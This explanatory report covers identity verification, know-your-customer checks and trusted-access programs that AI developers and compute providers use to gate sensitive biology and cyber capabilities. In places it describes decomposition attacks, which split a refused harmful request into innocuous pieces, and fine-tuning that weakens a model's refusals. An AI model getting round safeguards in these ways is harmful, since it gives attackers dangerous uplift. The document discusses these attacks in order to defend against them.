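# Identity checks and trusted-access programs for sensitive AI capabilities

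## What identity checks and access tiers are, and the problem they address

Identity checks and trusted-access programs let AI developers vary what a model will do depending on who is using it. Identity verification confirms that an applicant is a real, named person or organization, usually from a government ID, a live selfie or business records. A trusted-access program gives users who pass its vetting a model with fewer refusals, or a model that others cannot use. A program may have several access tiers, each with its own checks, permissions and conditions. Developers use these schemes chiefly in computer security and biology, where the same knowledge can often be used to protect people or to harm them.

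Suppose someone pastes forty lines of code into a chatbot and asks whether the function writes past the end of its memory buffer, and what input would make it crash. The program's maintainer needs the answer because a crashing input proves the flaw is real and lets her test the repair. An intruder needs it too, as a first step towards an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take over a machine. Both would type the same words. The model's developer sees only the text, and an intruder can easily add a line such as "I maintain this software", so the model has to either help both or refuse both.

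Many answers in biology are dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful ends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), a workshop paper from ETH Zurich, begins with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Vaccine designers need to know this, and so does anyone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Wybitul distinguishes over-refusal (turning away legitimate users) from under-refusal (serving malicious ones), and shows that under-refusal is worse than it looks because an attacker whose plainly harmful question is refused can break it into a series of ordinary ones and assemble the answers, a technique known as a decomposition attack.

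How much these measures matter depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Refusing a request protects nobody if a textbook gives the same answer. Developers now claim that their strongest models provide much more help than that. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that its own assessments show its Claude Fable 5 model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon.

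### The layers of access

Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that limit what a deployed model does for a user. Everyone who uses the public model is subject to its trained refusals. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests. The model can respond to context, but only to context that the user supplied and may have invented. Because the refusals are trained into the model, they are the same for every customer.

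A developer can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that scans a model's requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it scores as risky. A rerouted request, called a fallback, goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets a reply. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries rerouted this way, knowing that many of them would be harmless. The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, and people asking about lab results or symptoms gained most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Even a perfect classifier would stop a working virologist, because her requests are dual-use and the classifier can judge only their content.

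The next layer therefore reduces safeguards for vetted users. Because a classifier is separate from the model, the developer can loosen it for one account and leave it in place for all others without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026) describes such an arrangement, with three access tiers for security professionals.

The innermost layer is a separate model that only vetted users can call, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security version of one of its general models. Outsiders cannot use clever prompts to extract its capabilities because they cannot reach the model. Wybitul considers separate models highly robust against attack because the version available to unauthorized users does not contain the restricted knowledge. But he thinks the approach is impractical as a general solution, since a provider might have to train and maintain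 dozens of variants. Wrongly admitting someone is also riskier at this layer, because that user gets the full capability with fewer filters to catch misuse.

### What a check can establish

A provider can use a passport and a live selfie to tie an account to a person, and business records to tie it to a company that exists. An employer's confirmation shows where the applicant works, and a biosafety certificate shows that some authority has judged her competent to handle dangerous material. When the provider also establishes what the customer wants the service for before granting it, this is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking.

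Identity checks and access tiers mostly provide accountability. Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks, which he estimates cost under $2 per user through existing commercial services, to leave an audit trail for investigators and deter some people from attempting misuse. The trail depends on data retention, in which the provider keeps prompts and outputs for a period so that staff can find misuse afterwards. A verified name is of little use without stored requests. But storing requests with names attached also creates a surveillance risk and a target for thieves, as Wybitul acknowledges.

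Documents can make an applicant's stated purpose plausible to a reviewer, but they can't show what the applicant will do with the model. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, may have a real employer and a real contract and still use the model against a system whose owner never agreed. *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, makes a similar point about the software company Oracle's plan to require face checks before AI agents take sensitive actions. It says that verifying a person's identity "does not establish authorization for a particular action". Someone still has to check that the person is allowed to carry out that action. Trusted-access programs typically check identity at enrollment, before users make their day-to-day requests.

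These programs rest on the assumption that people who have given their names, and who have a job or a license to lose, will misuse a model less often than anonymous users. The assumption seems sound for lone criminals, but it is much weaker for state intelligence services, which can supply a real employee of a real company with genuine papers.

### Three proposals

The idea behind trusted-access programs is older than the programs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that AI researchers were wrong to focus on which models and code to publish, because a developer can let people use a model in limited ways without giving them a file they can copy and alter. Publishing only part of the information doesn't work for dual-use technology, because no amount of information permits only good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed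 to produce text, out of concern over offensive replies. Users couldn't use the chatbot at all unless they found substitute code online, which let them use it without restriction.

Shevlane's structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, and others are procedures, such as checking users' identities, vetting them and turning some away. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own copy without the restrictions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a customer's own data, is the standard way to alter one and can weaken its refusals. Distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, is a way to reproduce one. If the modification and reproduction controls fail, vetting is worth little, and no provider can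 check who uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The value of any access restriction therefore depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Shevlane adds that a developer who keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, which nobody can do with a published file. He answers the complaint that this concentrates power in AI companies by saying that governments could regulate decisions about access, or other bodies could make them.

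*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticizes developers for restricting cyber capabilities because of their harmful uses without asking whether important defenders could safely adopt them. Denying a capability to everyone can leave organizations exposed to attackers who have similar tools from elsewhere. The report proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to give defenders an advantage over attackers, and describes three approaches for rising levels of risk. Under Promote Access, the developer makes a low-risk capability widely available and may even subsidize it. Manage Access adds know-your-customer (KYC) checks and fine-grained permissions, which could let many security researchers generate exploits while the developer monitors them. Deny by Default limits access to a select few. In its most restrictive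 form, a government might run the model itself and stage attacks on other organizations' systems as a service, sharing the findings with defenders without giving them access to the tool.

Which approach applies depends on the model's capability, how securely the defender can use the tool, and how much the rest of society relies on that defender. In the report's worked example of Manage Access, infrastructure operators and software suppliers get access and small businesses do not. This is a coherent way to limit leaks, but it gives the least help to organizations that already have the fewest resources. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security firm Aisle, raised this objection to restricted models in general in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She argued that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else. The IAPS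 team raised a related concern in Lawfare once real programs existed. They compared Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's wider distribution and found that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity where organizations need it most.

Wybitul proposes basing the identity check on the content of the answer. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and each category has its own access requirement. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system refuses grey-zone requests by default and shows the user which credential they require. This makes decomposition attacks harder, because the innocuous-looking fragments also require a credential.

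Wybitul's argument for the scheme is strongest where a model already refuses too much. If a provider asks for verification only on requests it would otherwise decline, legitimate users who ignore the offer are no worse off. He adds that this need not reduce safety, because the provider can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. His case depends on that assumption, because every unlocked answer is one that an impostor could not have had before. For requests that models now answer freely, he concedes that verification would add friction, but tries to show that the effect is limited. He estimates that even if every pathogen-related query required verification, only 0.85% of queries would be affected. But that figure is an average over all users, and the friction would fall on people who work with pathogens. No one has tested the methods he suggests for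 classifying answers by risk.

The IAPS scheme and Wybitul's would treat the same applicant differently. Wybitul's would automatically grant access to a competent freelance researcher with a certificate. Under the IAPS scheme, her access would depend first on how much society would gain from it, and for a high-risk model she might be turned down in favor of a software supplier whose fixes reach millions. IAPS also suggests that where open models already match a capability, developers may as well promote access to it.

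### The precedent in banking

Banks check customers to keep criminals' money out and to leave records that investigators can follow, and the evidence is much better for the second purpose. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimated that the worldwide system has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what authorities recover, though he warned that the data are poorly validated and his findings not definitive. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite other estimates of 0.2% and 1.1% but explain that such figures are a poor guide, because the total of illicit money is largely guesswork and the sums seized can mislead on their own, since a system that deterred criminals very well would capture little. The blog post Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues, against critics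 like Pol, that controls work by making crime expensive. It cites Dutch police files on six cash-smuggling operations, in which moving drug money to Colombia cost 10–15% of its value, compared with perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer. The sample is small and covers only operations that the police broke up, and the comparison is with a world that has no controls. A review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, summarized in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder, but did find that banks' reports help the police build cases. In a US government survey of more than 5,000 staff at six agencies, which Judge and Kashyap describe, 72% said they had used such reports in existing investigations.

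The financial precedent suggests that people may avoid identity checks that apply only above a threshold. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) examined 150 million trades on 66 cryptocurrency exchanges over two months in 2020. On exchanges required to screen customers only from a set amount upwards, trades clustered just below that amount, which did not happen on exchanges required to screen everyone. A developer that requires identification only when a request looks dangerous creates a similar threshold, and users can try to stay below it with a decomposition attack. The paper trail, which is the better-supported benefit of bank checks, is also less useful for AI. Investigators can use bank records to trace money and sometimes recover it. An AI model's log may identify who made a request, but only after that person has the answer.

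## OpenAI's organization verification and other account-level ID checks

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government ID from developers who wanted to use some of its newest models through its API (application programming interface), which lets a company's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Once one person had shown an ID, the company's account gained "Verified Organization" status. OpenAI described this as a way to unlock its "most advanced models and capabilities" in an announcement that a developer pasted into the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*.

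At first, applicants needed a valid government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI supported, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI also said that not every organization would qualify, Rimjhim Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The process took a few minutes, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access*. Customers who skipped it kept access to the models they already had.

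OpenAI wrote that it was introducing verification because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, and that the check would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. The company did not respond when a reporter for IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* asked which threats it had in mind, so outsiders guessed. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) connected the check to OpenAI's recent decision to remove certain accounts of users from China and North Korea. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts at the research firm Forrester expected OpenAI to use the check to block developers from hostile countries, enforce usage limits, protect its models from theft (which would include distillation), and connect a real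 name to any dangerous prompt that got past the safeguards.

### What stayed locked

At first, verification was partly an alternative to spending more. OpenAI sorts API customers into five usage tiers by how much they have spent. These are separate from the access tiers of a trusted-access program. In 2025 OpenAI opened o3, then a new reasoning model, to customers in the top two usage tiers, with some exceptions. Customers in the lower three could get access by verifying, according to the OpenAI help text quoted in the thread *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*.

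Even customers in OpenAI's top spending tier had to verify to use some models and features. In *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a developer showed that o3 would answer an ordinary request but rejected one that asked for streaming, which delivers the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Another top-tier customer, in *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*, could not use OpenAI's image model at all without verifying. OpenAI then gave every customer access to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but again limited streaming to verified organizations. It also limited GPT-5's reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers, to those organizations.

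Some of these restrictions fit the stated reason badly. Someone who wants a harmful answer from GPT-5 loses nothing by waiting a few seconds for the full text. A developer made much the same complaint in a forum thread about the GPT-5 streaming lock, arguing that OpenAI should either open the model fully or close it fully. The lock on image generation makes more sense as a safety measure, because a convincing fake photograph does harm by itself and a name on the account helps investigators find whoever made it. The lock on reasoning summaries makes most sense as protection against copying, since a record of how a model reasons is useful for training a rival.

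Verified organizations can use some models and features that others cannot, but OpenAI does not relax the models' safeguards for them. If GPT-5 refused to answer a security researcher's question about an exploit, it would also have refused after she verified her identity.

### The check in late 2026

OpenAI still uses organization verification and has widened it. The text of *API Organization Verification* in force on November 17, 2026, which was already in place by August 10, covers "products, features, models, or programs" and divides the process into identity verification and business verification. A customer may need either or both, but advertisers need only business verification.

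The business check is closer to a KYC check than anything in the 2025 rules. OpenAI asks for the organization's registered name and address, and for accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI's services. It may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the organization. Reviewers may compare the answers with official business and tax records and run what OpenAI calls compliance or risk screening.

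OpenAI also tightened the limit on reusing an ID. Under the 90-day rule, one person could verify about four organizations a year. By August 2026, a person could verify only one account or organization and could not reuse the ID after a waiting period. OpenAI warned that repeated attempts could lead to blocked access. The change inconveniences consultants who administer accounts for several clients. Developers had already raised these consultants' difficulties under the looser rule.

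Applicants need a physical ID document, and OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. It accepts passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards. It rejects scans, photocopies, student cards and government-issued digital driver's licenses. Staff cannot manually override a failed result, and OpenAI does not explain individual decisions. Applicants can retry or appeal only if their verification process allows it. Rejected customers keep their existing access but do not get the new features.

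It is harder to establish which models still require the check, because OpenAI no longer names any on its verification page. OpenAI's *Image generation*, as it stood on September 21, 2026, warned developers that they "may" have to verify before using the GPT Image models. Its guide to reasoning models, dated November 22, 2026, gave the same warning about reasoning summaries from its latest models. The rule for text models appears looser. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, the entries for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026), GPT-6 Sol (September 22) and GPT-6.1 Sol (September 29) list prices and technical limits without making verification a condition. That is weak evidence, since OpenAI may still prompt individual customers to verify. But an ID was plainly no longer a standard requirement for the newest general model, as it had been for many o3 customers.

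OpenAI requires more than organization verification for its most sensitive capabilities. It describes verification as "one part of access eligibility" and tells customers that some programs also require a separate review. Customers need separate approvals for its security models, offered through a program called Daybreak, and its biology model GPT-6 Rosalind.

### ID checks on ordinary accounts

People who only chat with a model can also be asked for ID. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks ChatGPT users for more information to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and this may include a copy of a government ID. OpenAI makes no exceptions. The short explanation doesn't cover what triggers a request, what OpenAI stores or what happens to someone who cannot comply. OpenAI runs its age checks separately.

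Anthropic has published more about its own process. As of August 30, 2026, its *Identity verification on Claude* said that users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic does not name the capabilities, so users cannot predict which requests will prompt a check. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also noted that the capabilities were unnamed when the checks began.

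Anthropic's process resembles OpenAI's. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie, and someone verifying an organization also supplies its name, address and registration number. Persona Identities, an American identity-verification company, runs the check and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy them to its own systems. It also says it does not train models on the data or share it for marketing, but will disclose it in response to valid legal process.

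Anthropic's promises about how it uses verification data are slightly inconsistent. At the top of the page, it says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, but further down it adds meeting its "legal and safety obligations", which could cover much more.

Users get several attempts to pass Claude's identity check and can contact Anthropic through a form if none succeeds. Anthropic may still ban verified users who repeatedly break its rules, and banned users can appeal to its safeguards team.

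On June 8, 2026, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to cover verification data, and the update took effect on July 8. The changes apply only to consumer accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Some people suspected that Anthropic was preparing to use ID checks to limit access to its strongest models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic denied this, calling the policy "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

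### Persona and the privacy objection

The main objection to all of these checks is that people cannot change their faces after a theft the way they can change a stolen password. One developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* predicted in 2025 that customers' biometric data would be stolen by hackers or sold when a verification partner went bankrupt. Others refused on principle to give an outside company a picture of themselves.

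Critics got more concrete evidence in February 2026, when researchers looking into age checks on the chat platform Discord found that Persona had left front-end code, which runs in the visitor's browser, open to anyone on the internet. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that nearly 2,500 files were accessible on a server address authorized for US government use. The files showed that Persona's software could compare faces with watchlists and screen names against lists of politically exposed persons, meaning officials and others whom banks treat as a corruption risk. The researchers counted 269 separate checks (PiunikaWeb, 2026). One searched for matches in US death records, and another labelled some selfies "suspicious", but the criteria for this were not in the code.

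Persona disputed the significance of the exposed files. In a reply that the security company Malwarebytes added on March 13 to its article *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona said that the files came from an isolated testing environment, that no personal data had leaked, that none of its customers used all 269 checks, and that it worked with no federal agency. PiunikaWeb had reported that Persona obtained FedRAMP authorization, a US government security approval for cloud services, in October 2025. The two statements are compatible because the approval lets a company sell to agencies but doesn't mean that any agency has bought from it.

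The exposed code shows what Persona's software can do with a selfie, but not which of those features OpenAI or Anthropic uses. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, addressed OpenAI's case in emails he made public. According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet, Song wrote in one of them that OpenAI did not use Persona's watchlist matching for biometrics or its screening for politically exposed persons. The researcher who publishes as vmfunc was not satisfied with Song's first answer. Song had replied within a day and dealt with the exposed files, but he had not mentioned "openai-watchlistdb", a name from the researchers' findings that suggests a watchlist database for OpenAI. No one outside the companies has established whether OpenAI used these features. A careless vendor is a reason for concern, but the public evidence does not include a leaked ID or selfie from an OpenAI or Anthropic user.

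The companies have been vague about how long they keep the data. PiunikaWeb reported that OpenAI's stated retention period for biometric data was one year, and that the researchers had asked Song about an apparent mismatch. According to The Blaze, Song said Persona's maximum was three years. Both figures could be right, because Persona says its customers control deletion, and a customer may choose a shorter period. Anthropic says it sets the rules for how long Persona keeps its users' documents, but its verification page gives no period.

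Anthropic's choice also carries legal risk. Its policy covers a template of the user's face geometry, which Illinois law treats as biometric data. The Next Web reports penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent, and notes that Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under the same law. On the wider worry, Anthropic says that contracts limit what Persona may do with the data. Because Anthropic holds no copies of the images itself, a thief has fewer places to steal them from, but more documents are concentrated with one vendor, whose customers in early 2026 also included OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox.

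### Who the checks leave out, and who they never see

Developers in unsupported countries cannot satisfy OpenAI's rule. OpenAI blocked API access from China in 2024, so for developers there the ID check enforced an existing exclusion more strictly. Because OpenAI accepts residence permits, a developer who has emigrated to a supported country can probably qualify with the permit even if her passport does not count. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" without listing the exceptions. *Claude Now Requires Passport or ID Verification*, an AI Insight Log blog post and a weak source, raised the concern that Claude users without foreign documents would lose their access. Nobody has published figures on how many people either company has turned away.

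Another criticism is that the API check covers very few of the people who use the models. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew in 2025 that OpenAI was verifying organizations and not individual users. She called the check a "baby step" and warned that it gives "a false sense of security", because criminals break into a legitimate customer's machine and use its credentials. In her view, companies have to monitor every exchange with the model for abnormal behavior. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe was more favorable. He compared the check to KYC rules for cryptocurrency and thought it was a simple way to get some regulation without building a new system.

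Make, a platform on which businesses build automated workflows, illustrates Litan's point. When Make added a feature that depended on OpenAI's reasoning models, it told customers who connected their own OpenAI accounts to verify them or switch to another model. One alternative was GPT-5 through Make's own AI service, which did not require customers to verify with OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore know who Make is without knowing who is using the model through it.

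OpenAI has since built tools that work below the organization level. API customers can attach a code called a safety identifier to each request to mark which of their users sent it, and since June 23, 2026, a dashboard has shown them the blocked requests for each code. Customers assign these codes themselves, and OpenAI does not check them against anyone's ID. Since September 10, 2026, customers have also been able to set expiry dates on their API keys, the secret strings that identify an account, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

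## Customer checks for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises a different problem from prompting because it changes the model itself. The customer uploads examples of the answers she wants, and the host (the company that runs the training) adjusts the model's parameters, or adds a small set of new ones, until the model answers that way. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes when the customer did not intend it.

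If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, they stay weak for every later request, from anyone the customer lets use the model. A prompt that tricks a public model, by contrast, usually stops working once the developer notices it. The host's classifiers can still block some requests to the fine-tuned model, but only while it runs on the host's servers.

A host can check the customer's identity, the training data and the finished model. An ID check doesn't show what is in the data. Screening the data can catch a file of plainly harmful examples, though the host has to guess how the other data will affect the model. Testing the finished model measures that effect directly, but only on the questions the testers thought to ask. A host can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing.

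### OpenAI's withdrawal

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it was running customers' training data through automated moderation to find unsafe examples. By March 2026, its fine-tuning jobs also included an automated test of refusals, and jobs that did not pass the test failed. How identity checks apply to fine-tuning is less clear. The wording of OpenAI's organization verification is broad enough to cover fine-tuning, but the restrictions it introduced in 2026 depend on a customer's past use of the service, not on documents.

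OpenAI described those restrictions on its *Deprecations* page, which lists products it is retiring. From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one. From July 2, OpenAI also barred organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from starting jobs. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. On October 23, 2026, it was due to remove tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models.

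For someone who wants to weaken a model's refusals, the wind-down is a bigger obstacle than an ID check, because new customers cannot start a job even with a passport and a registered company. Dishonest long-standing customers can continue until January, as can anyone who has stolen such a customer's account, so OpenAI still depends on its data screening and model tests during the wind-down. All the tuned versions on the October list are based on models from 2025 or earlier, so a weakened copy of one would be much less capable than the models OpenAI offers only through its security and biology programs.

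OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn the service for safety reasons. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI's email to developers said that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. A customer who quoted the email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. The timetable also fits a business decision better than an emergency. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster when safety or compliance requires it, yet it gave active fine-tuning customers eight months. It shut out new customers on the day of the announcement, but a company may do that for ordinary business reasons when it closes a product.

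The decision also applies only to self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start jobs without dealing with OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI tunes models for large clients under individual contracts, it will know those clients far better than it could from an ID check.

### Microsoft and Tinker

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, instead extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers in February 2026 (davevoutila, 2026). *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's Foundry blog, advertises Foundry as the only place to tune these models and claims that hundreds of customers have processed "trillions of tokens" (the word fragments that models process) with tuned versions. Both companies therefore favored existing customers, although Microsoft did so to keep a product going and OpenAI to close one.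 An existing customer has a payment history and usually a contract, which are some evidence of its identity, but neither company described favoring existing customers as a safety measure.

Businesses can still use other hosts after OpenAI's withdrawal. Google and Amazon have sold fine-tuning on their cloud platforms, and newer companies specialize in tuning open-weight models. One of these is Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, which offers a service called Tinker. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker started in October 2025 as a private beta, a trial for selected users, and that the company said researchers at Stanford University and the AI safety lab Redwood Research were already using it. The company decides whom to admit during a private beta, which is a form of vetting.

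Thinking Machines made the service generally available on December 12, 2025, and added Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model that is very good at operating other software, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company also added a way to test a model with prompts during training, which developers use to see whether the tuning is working. A host could use the same kind of test to see whether a model has begun to answer requests it used to refuse.

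Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* require customers to follow an acceptable use policy and take responsibility for anyone they let into their accounts. The company has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' activity and content, through automated tools or staff review, so the terms do not commit it to inspecting training files. A separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated on July 15, also applies when customers use Tinker to tune models the company has released. Anyone who downloads one of those models also agrees to the policy, but the company has little means of enforcing it on computers it does not control.

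Even strict checks at Tinker would have limited effect, because a refused customer could download most of the same models and tune them elsewhere. The hardware and skill this requires deter some people. OpenAI's checks matter more, because customers cannot get the parameters of its main commercial models and can tune them only where OpenAI or Microsoft allows it.

OpenAI relied mainly on data screening and model tests, rather than identity checks, to control fine-tuning while the service was open. It then withdrew the service from new customers, which removed the risk from them altogether. The screening is harder to assess than the withdrawal, because a count of blocked jobs would not show how many harmful ones got through, while the withdrawal works whether or not OpenAI can recognize bad data or a false applicant. But the withdrawal also turned away every honest new customer, which identity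 checks are supposed to avoid.

### Checking the customers of computing providers

No model provider checks a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model, but that person may still need to rent computers. Some researchers and officials have therefore proposed that companies supplying computing power run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that the US government should make sure these companies do so, because training and running highly capable models takes a great deal of computing power.

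Egan and Heim's scheme would set a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time to capture high-risk development of the most advanced models without burdening everyone else. The government would also tell providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would need the expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it, and the cooperation of other countries, since customers could otherwise rent compute abroad. Egan and Heim consider the scheme more precise and flexible than existing measures for controlling AI development, but accept that it would not address every risk from AI.

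The compute threshold makes the scheme a poor fit for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would also exempt most people who fine-tune. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also the many companies and universities that rent similar amounts of compute for harmless work. Customers could also stay just under the threshold, as the cryptocurrency traders Nershi studied did, or split a large job among several providers unless the providers compared records.

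### The 2024 proposal and its fate

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have reached many more customers. It covered "infrastructure as a service", in which companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out processing, storage and networks. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would have imposed know-your-customer (KYC), monitoring and reporting duties on US providers and their foreign resellers.

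The proposal combined two policies. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the president had told the Commerce Secretary in a 2021 executive order to propose KYC rules against foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered foreign customers who train large models. Providers would therefore have had to identify all their foreign customers and report any whose work could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

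The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the aim but objected to how much data the rule would make providers collect. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking its American customers for proof too. For foreign customers, the provider would have had to keep names, addresses, payment details and phone numbers for long periods, plus the internet address, date and time of each visit to the account, and the department could have demanded these records.

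CDT's main legal objection to the reports on AI training was that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, bars providers from handing over some of the customer information in them without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT also thought the description of the models was vague enough to cover many ordinary ones. It asked the department to drop the compulsory reports, exempt providers covered by the act or explain how the reports could be reconciled with it. These objections are stronger for fine-tuning, because a provider can tell that a customer is tuning a model for cyberattacks only by looking closely at what she is doing on its machines.

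The Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the rule. The AGORA database's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as proposed and not enacted in a summary based on a copy from March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no matching final rule, though regulation-tracking sites can miss documents. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was part of the rule's basis. The 2021 order is still in effect. Trump's March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed that order among the measures taken under it. The department could therefore probably return to the identification half of the proposal without a new order.

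### The rules on remote access to chips

The US government has instead put customer checks into its export controls on advanced chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies can get licenses to sell certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

BIS followed with a broader rule to stop companies in restricted countries from using data centers elsewhere to rent computing power they could not legally import. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with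 headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022.

Under the KYC duty, the chip supplier must find out whether the data center checks its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of those checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If a data center cannot or will not supply the information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The law firm WilmerHale goes further in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), saying that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation.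 It adds that the duty can extend to a permitted customer that trains or provides AI models for a restricted company. A supplier may therefore have to ask about its customer's customers, whom OpenAI's organization check does not cover.

The November rule does much less than the 2024 proposal to identify people who might fine-tune a model for harm. It concerns foreign data centers and a customer's nationality, so it doesn't cover an American criminal or a European one renting servers at home. Even a Chinese company that only tunes existing models would usually stay below the compute threshold. BIS adds up compute across data centers that are linked and share work, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a job among them. A company could still stay below it at each data center by renting from unconnected ones.

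The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS (2026) described the rule in its announcement as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. Data centers that already provide significant compute to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

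## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak

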